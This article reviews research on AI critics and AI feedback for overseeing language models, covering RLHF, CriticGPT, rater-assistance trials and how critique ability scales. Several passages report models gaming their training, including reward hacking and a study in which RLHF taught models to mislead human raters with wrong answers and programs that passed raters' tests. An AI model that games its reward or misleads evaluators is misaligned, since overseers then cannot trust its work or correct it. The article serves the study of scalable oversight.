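# Do stronger language models give better critiques and AI feedback?

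## What are model-written critiques and AI feedback?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then adjust it to make its answers more useful, accurate and safe. To do this, they need judgments about which answers are good. People used to supply nearly all of these judgments, but language models now supply many of them, and judgments from a model are usually called AI feedback. A model can write a critique, which is a comment in ordinary language that points out a flaw in an answer ("this function fails when the list is empty"). It can also give only a score or a choice between two answers, which developers can use to train another model.

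### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Both practices grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that the AI company OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to users' requests, and they trained a pretrained model to imitate those answers. The part that uses preferences then runs as follows:

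1. The developers give a prompt to the policy (the model in training) and sample several answers.
2. Raters, people paid to evaluate answers, rank the answers or pick the better of two.
3. The developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second language model, altered so that it gives each answer a single number.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers earn higher numbers.

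The developers can then sample from the improved policy and go round again.

Raters compare answers because comparing is less work than writing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer that a model could imitate. To get from choices to numbers, developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their hidden scores, r(A) and r(B):

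P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the last step, the policy is trained to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift too far and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking.

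The procedure depends on what raters notice. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons on about 33,000 training prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so in that step the reward model scored every answer in place of the raters. Suppose a rater compares two summaries and picks the smoother one, missing that it contains an invented date. After enough such comparisons, the reward model gives points for smoothness and takes none off for invented dates, and the policy learns to write smoothly but not to avoid inventing dates. Averaging over thousands of comparisons partly cancels out random slips, but not errors that most raters share. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave this as a reason for building critics, since a model may otherwise learn to give answers that look good to the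 evaluator but are systematically flawed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, expected the problem to grow, because at some point even experienced experts will no longer be able to assess a model's answers reliably.

### Scalable oversight

Research on this difficulty is called scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) used the term mainly for the problem of having too little time to evaluate a system's work. In its example, the reward for an office-cleaning robot would ideally depend on how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the room for hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can satisfy without cleaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*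 (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to ability, since the overseer may be worse than the system at most of the skills the task requires. It also promoted an experimental design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts, let the participants work with the model's help, and bring in the experts only at the end to check the result.

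Much of the hope for scalable oversight rests on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to confirm the answer is easy. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, built a research programme on this idea, in which models trained at one stage help people evaluate the models of the next. If this holds, an evaluator can supervise work that it could not have done itself, and a critic can be useful to the rater without being better than the policy. But Leike and colleagues explicitly listed it as an assumption, and only for "many tasks". They noted that a bare yes or no can be as hard to check as to produce, though asking for an explanation usually restores the advantage. Saunders and colleagues pointed to questions such as how to solve climate change,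 where checking an answer leads to economic questions that are just as hard. Even when checking is easier for people, it may not be easier for language models, so this has to be tested in experiments.

### Critic, self-critic and judge

A model can enter this process at several places, and evidence about one of them does not carry over automatically to the others.

A model can serve as a critic that helps a human rater. It receives a question and an answer and writes a critique. The rater reads the critique, decides whether its comments are right, and rates the answer. The rater can catch the model's mistakes before they affect the training data, although a persuasive false comment can mislead the rater. The critic is useful if the rater does better with it than alone.

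A model can also criticise its own answer and then revise it, possibly with no person involved. Constitutional AI trains a model on answers revised in this way, with a written list of principles to guide the criticism. The aim is a revision that is better than the original. Saunders and colleagues distinguish revisions that follow a critique from revisions made when the model is simply told to improve its answer. This comparison is needed because a second attempt may help even when the critique contributes nothing.

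AI feedback can replace the human rater. In one method, an AI labeler picks the better of two answers, and the developers fit a reward model to its choices as they would to a person's. In another, an AI judge scores each answer, or accepts or rejects it, and that verdict is the reward. Both methods are called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Nobody reviews the individual judgments, so their errors pass directly into training.

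McAleese and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" only for helping a human judge, and treat self-correction as separate. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term more broadly, to cover both feedback from a powerful model and a critic that assists human annotators.

### Stronger in what sense, and compared with what?

"Stronger" most often means more pretraining, meaning a larger network, more text and more computation. Researchers measure strength in different ways. McAleese and colleagues gave the size of their models as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Saunders and colleagues had five models whose sizes were not directly comparable, so they ranked them by their loss on the fine-tuning data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou,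 Xu and colleagues (2025) measured a judge's strength by how often it solves the same kind of problem itself, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem.

A model can also become stronger by being trained to evaluate. McAleese and colleagues started their critic, CriticGPT, from the same pretrained model as the version of ChatGPT they compared it with, then trained it on people's ratings of critiques. A model can also use more computation when judging, by writing out its reasoning before the verdict or by drafting many critiques and keeping the best. CriticGPT also did the latter, searching over 28 candidate critiques for each answer. These ways of becoming stronger support different claims about progress. If critics improve only after people have rated thousands of critiques, each improvement needs new human work, and a larger model alone won't produce it.

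In either sense, the improvement can be absolute or relative. A judge improves in absolute terms if it catches more of the flaws in a fixed set of answers, and in relative terms if it catches a larger share of the flaws in what the newest policies write. Saunders and colleagues described two competing trends, in which evaluators get better while the flaws that remain in the answers may get subtler.

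Some invented numbers show how the two can diverge. Given 100 wrong answers from an old policy, an old judge rejects 60 and a new judge rejects 80. Given 100 wrong answers from a new policy, the new judge rejects only 50. The new judge is better than the old one on the same answers, but it catches a smaller share of the new policy's errors than the old judge caught of the old policy's. This lower catch rate does not by itself mean that more errors get through, because the new policy also makes fewer mistakes. If the old policy was wrong on 40 questions in 100 and the new one is wrong on 20, then 16 wrong answers got past the old judge and 10 get past the new one. A falling catch rate is more worrying when the policy trains against that judge, because training then favours whichever errors the judge misses.

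An experiment has to vary the judge and the answering model separately to distinguish the two kinds of improvement. Zhou and colleagues did this by having each of 15 models judge the answers of all 15.

### How studies measure critics and judges

The basic measures for critiques are recall, the share of an answer's flaws that the critique names, and precision, the share of the critique's comments that are right. If a critic makes five comments on an answer with four flaws, and three of the comments are right and name different flaws, recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5. If two of the right comments named the same flaw, precision would still be 3/5 but recall would drop to 2/4. Raising one measure tends to lower the other. If the critic in the first case adds five more comments, of which one names the remaining flaw and the other four are wrong, recall rises to 4/4 but precision falls to 4/10,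 and the rater has to read six wrong comments.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) made this kind of counting systematic in *The Critique of Critique* by splitting each critique into the smallest statements that stand on their own. This makes precision easy to define, but recall needs a complete list of the flaws, which doesn't exist for most real answers. Sun and colleagues used a reference critique written by GPT-4 as the list. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into working code and then checked whether the critic found them. Both methods measure recall only for flaws that a person or model already knew about.

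Counting also gives every flaw the same weight. A critique that describes one serious bug and makes one false claim has a precision of 1/2, while a critique with two correct quibbles has a precision of 1, yet most programmers would rather have the first. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked contractors to rate overall helpfulness separately. Similarly, under the scoring rubric in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), a critique can get full marks for strength even if some of what it says is wrong.

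When a judge accepts or rejects answers, its true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A false positive here is a missed error, whereas programmers use the term for a false alarm. These rates matter most for a reference-free judge, which sees the question and the answer but has no correct answer to compare it with.

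*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) shows how a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates affect training. Suppose an accepted answer receives a reward of 1 and a rejected one receives 0. If the true-positive rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 30%, a correct answer receives 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The policy can learn from the difference of 0.6. If the difference is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, the reward favours wrong answers. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. It no longer holds if some feature of the wording, such as a confident opening phrase, makes acceptance more likely, because the policy can learn to produce that feature.

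Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It can overstate how good a judge is, since one that accepts every answer scores 90% on a set in which 90% of the answers are correct. The same judge scores 50% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted (the true-positive rate) and the share of wrong answers rejected. For judges that choose between two answers, accuracy is the share of pairs in which they pick the right one, and guessing scores 50%. "Right" may mean correct according to an answer key or only preferred by raters. When it means preferred by raters, a judge is marked down for noticing a flaw that the raters overlooked.

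Win rate is the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers one model's output to another's, with a tie counting as half a win. Some studies convert win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Win rate is commonly used for open-ended tasks such as summarising or giving advice because it requires neither an answer key nor a list of flaws. However, evaluators can miss flaws, so a model can raise its win rate either by removing flaws or by making them harder to notice.

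## Do model-written critiques help people find flaws they would miss?

In two OpenAI experiments, raters who saw model-written critiques found more flaws than raters who worked alone. It is less certain that they were also better at judging which answers were right, and in some later trials a model's help made raters' judgments worse.

### What unaided raters miss

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could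 run. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

These raters accepted far more of the model's wrong answers after RLHF. For questions about passages, the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was trained on people's verdicts on this kind of question, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was trained on general chat preferences. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. RLHF hardly increased how often the model's answers were correct. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, since raters used all three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

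Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind this experiment and found serious faults in the training. The code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer, and the reward model never saw the passage. A policy trained this way has little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound correct. Chandna and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human raters.

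This objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the measurements of the raters much less. Even though the raters had the passage, they accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had been rewarded in training for sounding right.

Reviewers can miss many flaws even when they take much longer than three minutes. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about fifty minutes per answer, and could run the code and look things up. They still missed many bugs that other contractors had inserted, and caught far fewer than the models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. A critic could plausibly help with the first two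 by suggesting more things to check and supplying the missing knowledge.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries. Raters received a text of up to a few thousand words and a summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. They then listed as many flaws in the summary as they could find, with no time limit. Some raters worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, ordered by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. These raters could copy a critique into their list with one click and then edit it.

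The model that served as critic wrote one set of summaries. A person wrote a second set honestly and a third with deliberate, hard-to-detect flaws. Raters reviewed each type of summary either with or without help, which made six conditions. Six raters worked on each text, one per condition, so that nobody saw the same text twice.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which the rater found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
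| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which the rater found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of raters' critiques of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Across all three kinds of summary, raters who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, but raters also found more major flaws and inaccuracies.

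We can't tell from the figures for model-written summaries alone whether the critiques were good. The critic had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary, and a rater who reads eight of them may accept some that are wrong. Accepting wrong critiques would raise the number of criticised summaries and lower the ratings, just as accepting valid ones would. Saunders and colleagues planted flaws to rule this out. The person who wrote a misleading summary knew what was wrong with it, and could check whether raters had found that flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid. The rise from 27% to 45% in how often raters found the planted flaw is therefore the experiment's best evidence that critiques reveal real flaws, although raters with critiques still missed it more than half the time.

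The share of valid critiques stayed roughly steady with help, so the number of invalid critiques rose along with the number of valid ones. Dividing the number of valid critiques by their share gives a total of about 0.85 critiques per summary without help and 1.35 with it, which means invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Whether this matters depends on how the critiques are used. An author revising a summary can ignore a mistaken critique, but a rater who takes off points for it adds an error to the training data.

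Another reason for caution is that the person who judged the critiques came from the same pool as the raters and had no answer key beyond the planted flaw. When two raters compared critiques for helpfulness, they agreed only about 75% of the time. The critic had also learned from critiques written by this pool, so it may mostly have helped raters find flaws they could have found themselves with more care. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that the summaries were not really hard for people to evaluate. The experiment shows that critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise have overlooked, but it doesn't show that critiques help with flaws people are unable to find alone.

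### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues chose a more demanding task two years later. Their critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code that ChatGPT had written in response to requests like those of real users. The earlier critic had learned by imitating people's critiques, which made it unlikely to write one that no rater would have written. McAleese and colleagues instead trained CriticGPT with RLHF, so that it learned from judgments about which critiques were better. Most of the training data came from the following procedure:

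1. A contractor edits an answer from ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic overlooks the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares three model-written critiques with the description from step 1. Each gets a score for whether it mentions the bug, whether it omits other serious problems, whether it contains quibbles or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
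4. The researchers fit a reward model to the overall scores and train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The inserted bug makes the comparison in step 3 easier, because the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique should mention. When contractors compared critiques of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on such comparisons did much worse, although McAleese and colleagues measured this with an automated evaluation by GPT-4, not with people.

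Training did not remove the trade-off between recall and precision, so McAleese and colleagues added a search that lets developers choose how many comments they want. It runs for four rounds. In each round, the procedure forces the critic to quote another piece of the answer, which makes it write another comment. The critic writes four versions in the first round, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic then continues each of these in four ways, and so on. This gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques, and the search selects the one with the highest value of

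reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

Here λ is the amount each comment adds to a critique's score. Suppose a critique with three comments starts with a score of 2.0 and one with five comments starts with 1.4. If λ is 0.2, the shorter critique has the higher total, 2.6 to 2.4. If λ is 0.4, the longer one does, 3.4 to 3.2. Developers can change λ without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

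### What CriticGPT added to human review

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors who did not know where a critique came from preferred CriticGPT's to another contractor's in 63% of comparisons. On code with inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time. Two things probably contribute to this gap: inserted bugs are harder for people to spot, and CriticGPT trained on bugs of that kind. McAleese and colleagues found that the trained critic, when used without the search, had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

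To test CriticGPT on known natural errors, McAleese and colleagues used answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. Someone had therefore already caught each of these errors without a critic. The 63% indicates that CriticGPT writes good reviews of such code, but is weak evidence of how well CriticGPT handles errors that unaided raters overlook.

In one published example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens a file only if it lies inside the folder "/safedir". Its function checked only whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this security hole, but it also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. In another example, at least one of its comments described a bug that did not exist.

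A person working with the critic can remove some of its false or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues tested this by giving contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's critique. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own. These teams' reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by contractors alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those by contractors alone. Contractors preferred the teams' reviews to unaided human ones in 60% of comparisons, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone. So the person mainly helped by filtering the critique, and most of the extra coverage came from the model.

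McAleese and colleagues also looked for flaws that people had missed. They ran CriticGPT on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

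These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a general re-rating. If CriticGPT had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, for example, answers with serious problems would make up 6% of the total, no more than the second raters found without critiques. The people with critiques may also have marked answers down for complaints that were wrong, since there was no independent check. Still, the result suggests that a critic can pick out answers worth a second look, and that CriticGPT's training on code carried over to other subjects.

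### Finding flaws and choosing the better answer

In RLHF, raters usually have to choose the better of two answers, and finding a flaw in one doesn't settle the choice if the other is also flawed. Saunders and colleagues first tried an experiment with comparisons, but found it harder to work with and switched to finding flaws.

McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people pick the correct program from a pair, in an experiment they report only in an appendix. They took hard problems from programming competitions and paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct one. They could not run the code, but they could read a critique of each program. McAleese and colleagues describe the results as "broadly negative". The contractors were slightly more accurate with critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant.

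The researchers suspected that the critic had been at a disadvantage. To get correct solutions to problems this hard, they had sampled many programs from ChatGPT, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique. It was also an early critic that did not use the search. A later critic with more attempts might do better, so this result doesn't rule out critiques helping with comparisons. But this was the only CriticGPT experiment in which an objective test decided whether raters had reached the right verdict. The other results rest on known bugs or on people's opinions of critiques.

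McAleese and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that better labels would lead to a better policy. The ideal experiment would train one policy on labels from unaided raters and another on labels from raters with critiques, then compare the code that the two policies write. They considered this too expensive. They also noted that the assumption might fail because critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones. If ten raters all read critiques from one model that wrongly criticizes a harmless way of writing loops, they may all rate code that uses it lower. Averaging over raters can't remove an error they share, so the policy will learn to avoid such loops.

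The code in these experiments was also short. CriticGPT did not have to follow a program across several files, and McAleese and colleagues did not examine bugs that span many lines and are hard to explain in a single comment.

### When help makes raters worse

A false critique does harm only if the rater believes it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind using a fact-checking task. Raters recruited online judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The researchers also trained a model to judge the sentences by splitting each one into claims, searching the web, quoting evidence, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among several raters.

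When an assistant is better than the person it assists, the person can score higher just by following its answers. To find cases where this wouldn't work, Jain and colleagues ran the model 50 times per sentence and measured how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Help on these sentences is risky, because a rater who always follows the model will do worse than one who ignores it. Leaving them to people and the rest to the model was 89.3% accurate overall, better than either alone.

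Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of help. Raters who saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the model too much. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence worked better, because this helped raters when the model was right without hurting them when the model was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. People judged 280 sentences and the model still judged the rest, so the gain must have come from those 280. This implies that people's accuracy on them rose from 71% to about 85%.

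The advantage disappeared as raters gained practice. Evidence alone stopped helping them, and help that steered them towards a conclusion became harmful. An experiment in which each rater takes part only once would miss this effect, which matters because the raters who produce training data may do the job for months.

These trials concern facts, whereas a rater can often test a critique of code. But critiques resemble the more harmful kind of help, since they state a conclusion and argue for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. Jain and colleagues' findings suggest that a critic should give the rater something to check, such as an input on which a program fails or the sentence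 in the source that contradicts a summary.

Neither of the two experiments in this section that used a full human team settles whether critics will help people more or less as both critics and policies get stronger, or how well debate between two models helps a rater.

### Critics in everyday work

Outside experiments, people are busy and can ignore a critic. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference where reviews of submitted papers are often vague. They randomly selected about half of the nearly 45,000 reviews to receive private, optional feedback from a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 model. The system prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to parts of the paper that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks.

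Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, against 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Counting these as unrevised lowers the figure to about 22%, still more than twice the control rate. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. However, in all 100 cases the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result covers only reviewers who took the feedback seriously. Across all the reviews, reviewers adopted about 18% of the suggestions.

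The trial provides strong evidence that feedback from a model changes what people write. It provides hardly any evidence on whether people find more flaws, because Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to suggest new criticisms. The system also rarely commented on reviewers' misunderstandings, since it had to be certain of the error and quote the passage that proved it. Papers whose reviewers received feedback were accepted slightly more often (32.3% versus 30.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

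In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that OpenAI has used to comment on proposed changes to its own code. They call CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment because it was designed for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can read all of a project's files and run code. In their human evaluation, the model found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw only the changed lines.

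They also decided to avoid false alarms even if the reviewer then found somewhat fewer bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if

P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm costs another 10. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct is then worth 24 − 5 − 2 = 17 minutes. One with a 30% chance is worth 9 − 5 − 7 = −3 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even point is 37.5%. If a missed bug could cause a serious failure, the benefit is much larger and even doubtful comments become worth making.

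Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, the company's programming model, the figure was 46%. So programmers often find the comments worth acting on, but they may make needless changes or ignore correct warnings. Trębacz and colleagues worried that teams would take a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. The researchers report that fewer changes needed bug fixes after entering the main code, but they give no figures and no comparison with programmers who worked without the reviewer.

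## Do critiques improve with scale faster than answers become harder to criticise?

Researchers found that larger models were better at finding faults in their own summaries and answers to maths problems, even though those answers had fewer faults. The pattern does not hold for every task. It is also clearer for noticing that an answer is wrong than for explaining what is wrong with it, and a rater needs the explanation.

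Larger models should be better critics, but the flaws left in their answers may also be subtler. A critic of the same strength may overlook these flaws for the same reason that the model that wrote the answer failed to avoid them. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, suspected that self-critique would be difficult because a model aware of a flaw would logically not have produced it.

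### Self-critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues had each of their five models summarise texts and criticise its own summaries. Raters judged whether each critique was valid and helpful. The stronger models, meaning those with lower loss on the fine-tuning data, wrote more summaries in which raters found no flaw. These made up over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest models'.

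The share of helpful critiques rose with scale, even though better summaries should have lowered it, because the critic had to find fault with every summary, including perfect ones. The share also rose when Saunders and colleagues counted only summaries in which a rater had found a flaw.

They then had models criticise each other's summaries, which separates the two trends. A given critic wrote helpful critiques less often when the summaries came from a stronger model, even among summaries with a known flaw. For a given set of summaries, stronger critics wrote helpful critiques more often. When the critic and summariser grew together, the critic's improvement outweighed the added difficulty.

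This is the most direct evidence that critics can keep up as answers become harder to criticise, but it covers only flaws that people can recognise. A summary counted as flawless if the rater found nothing wrong with it, and raters in the assistance experiment overlooked many flaws when they worked alone. If stronger models make subtler mistakes, raters will miss more of them, and the comparison will leave those mistakes out. The results may therefore overstate how well critics keep up. Even the best critic's critiques were still much less helpful than those written by people.

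Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had "no strong reason" to believe the trend was fundamental. They had trained their models only to imitate people's answers and critiques, and did not know whether the trend would hold if they used reinforcement learning for both. RLHF rewards a policy for answers in which raters find no fault, so its flaws could become harder to find, and critics might not improve fast enough to keep up.

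They also tried four synthetic tasks, on which a program could check both the answers and the critiques:

- adding two six-digit numbers
- finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT)
- putting words in alphabetical order
- answering multiple-choice questions about a text (RACE)

A valid critique had to identify a specific error, for example by giving a wrong digit and its correct value. Larger models were generally better at criticising wrong answers, but the trend was less consistent than on summaries. The effect of size is also harder to isolate, because each model learned to criticise from its own set of mistakes, while all five had the same training data for summaries.

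### How much scale is critique training worth?

McAleese and colleagues tested critics of different sizes, all from the GPT-4 family, on code into which contractors had inserted bugs. Larger models missed fewer bugs, and at every size contractors preferred the critiques of CriticGPT, a model trained as a critic, to those of ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few bugs as CriticGPT did without its search procedure.

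They call the estimate naive because it assumes the trend for ChatGPT continues unchanged well beyond the models they tested. A small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated compute. If the share of missed bugs falls by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, and CriticGPT is 15 points ahead, ChatGPT needs 10^1.5, or about 32, times the compute to catch up. If each tenfold increase is worth only 7.5 points, it needs 100 times the compute, and if it is worth 15 points, only 10 times.

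The choice of bugs also favours CriticGPT, which was trained on inserted bugs. Contractors looked for bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed, and for much of the project that critic was ChatGPT, so these bugs probably make ChatGPT look weaker than a neutral selection would. On naturally occurring errors, CriticGPT without the search could cover fewer of the serious problems than ChatGPT. That version of ChatGPT had received more training, though, and CriticGPT did better than a version with a similar amount. The factor of 30 is therefore an estimate for one kind of bug, and can't be treated as a general measure of how much model size critique training can replace.

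Critics of every size reviewed the same kind of inserted bug, so the curves show absolute improvement. They do not show whether a critic the size of GPT-4 finds a larger share of GPT-4's own bugs than a small critic finds of a small model's bugs.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also separates the effect of model size from that of critique training. It trains critics of three sizes from the open Qwen2.5 family and measures how well they identify errors and how often they reach a correct solution after criticising a wrong one.

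| Parameters of the trained critic | Identifying errors (F1 score) | Correct after critique |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| 7 billion | 29.9% | 51.2% |
| 72 billion | 45.1% | 58.3% |

For the largest critic, increasing the training examples from 10,000 to 170,000 raised the F1 score from 37.8% to 45.1%, about half the gain from increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Scores were still rising at the largest model size and dataset tested, though the gains from extra data shrank after the first 20,000 examples.

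### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues designed a test for this that puts three abilities on one scale: generating answers, discriminating between good and bad ones, and writing critiques. For each question it runs as follows:

1. The model writes two answers. The average quality of a single answer is the generator's score.
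2. The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw. The answer with the lower estimate is the discriminator's choice.
3. The model writes a critique of each answer, and a person rates how serious the problem is, treating an invalid critique as no problem. The answer with the less serious problem is the critique's choice.
4. Raters assess the chosen answers, for example by comparing them with an ordinary answer from the same model.

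Choosing at random gives a 50% win rate in step 4. If the ordinary answer is picked at random from the original two, a perfect choice gives 75%. Half the time the ordinary answer is the same as the chosen answer, which counts as half a win, and the rest of the time the chosen answer wins, so the win rate is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

The differences between the three scores are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. If the discriminator's choices win 65% of comparisons and the critique's choices win 60%, the model is 5 percentage points better at detecting flaws than at explaining them. A model choosing between two answers to the same question gets no credit for recognising that the question is hard, as it could if accuracy were measured on a mixed set of answers. Using pairs also allows a fairer comparison between models whose answers are flawed at different rates.

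On summaries, both methods gave better choices than chance, and the discriminator did better than the critiques. The critiques improved with scale, but the gap between them and the model's ability to detect bad summaries stayed about the same. Giving the person eight critiques of each answer instead of one helped, but the results still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's.

Among the synthetic tasks, the discriminator did better on 3-SAT, while critiques did better on addition and RACE. The gap between them may have shrunk with scale on most of these tasks, but it grew on RACE.

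Critiques can outperform the discriminator because a person or program checks them. If a critic wrongly guesses that a digit is incorrect, the check will reject the guess, whereas nothing corrects the discriminator's mistakes. On realistic tasks, the discriminator has a different advantage because it can use clues unrelated to any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries often have problems. A positive gap therefore doesn't prove that the model has identified a specific flaw and failed to mention it.

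McAleese and colleagues ran into another difficulty when they tried to measure the gap on code. They trained discriminators to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a program, and larger discriminators did better. But in the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator evidently doesn't capture everything a model can detect, so its score isn't an upper limit on how well critics can do. McAleese and colleagues left the question of the gap open.

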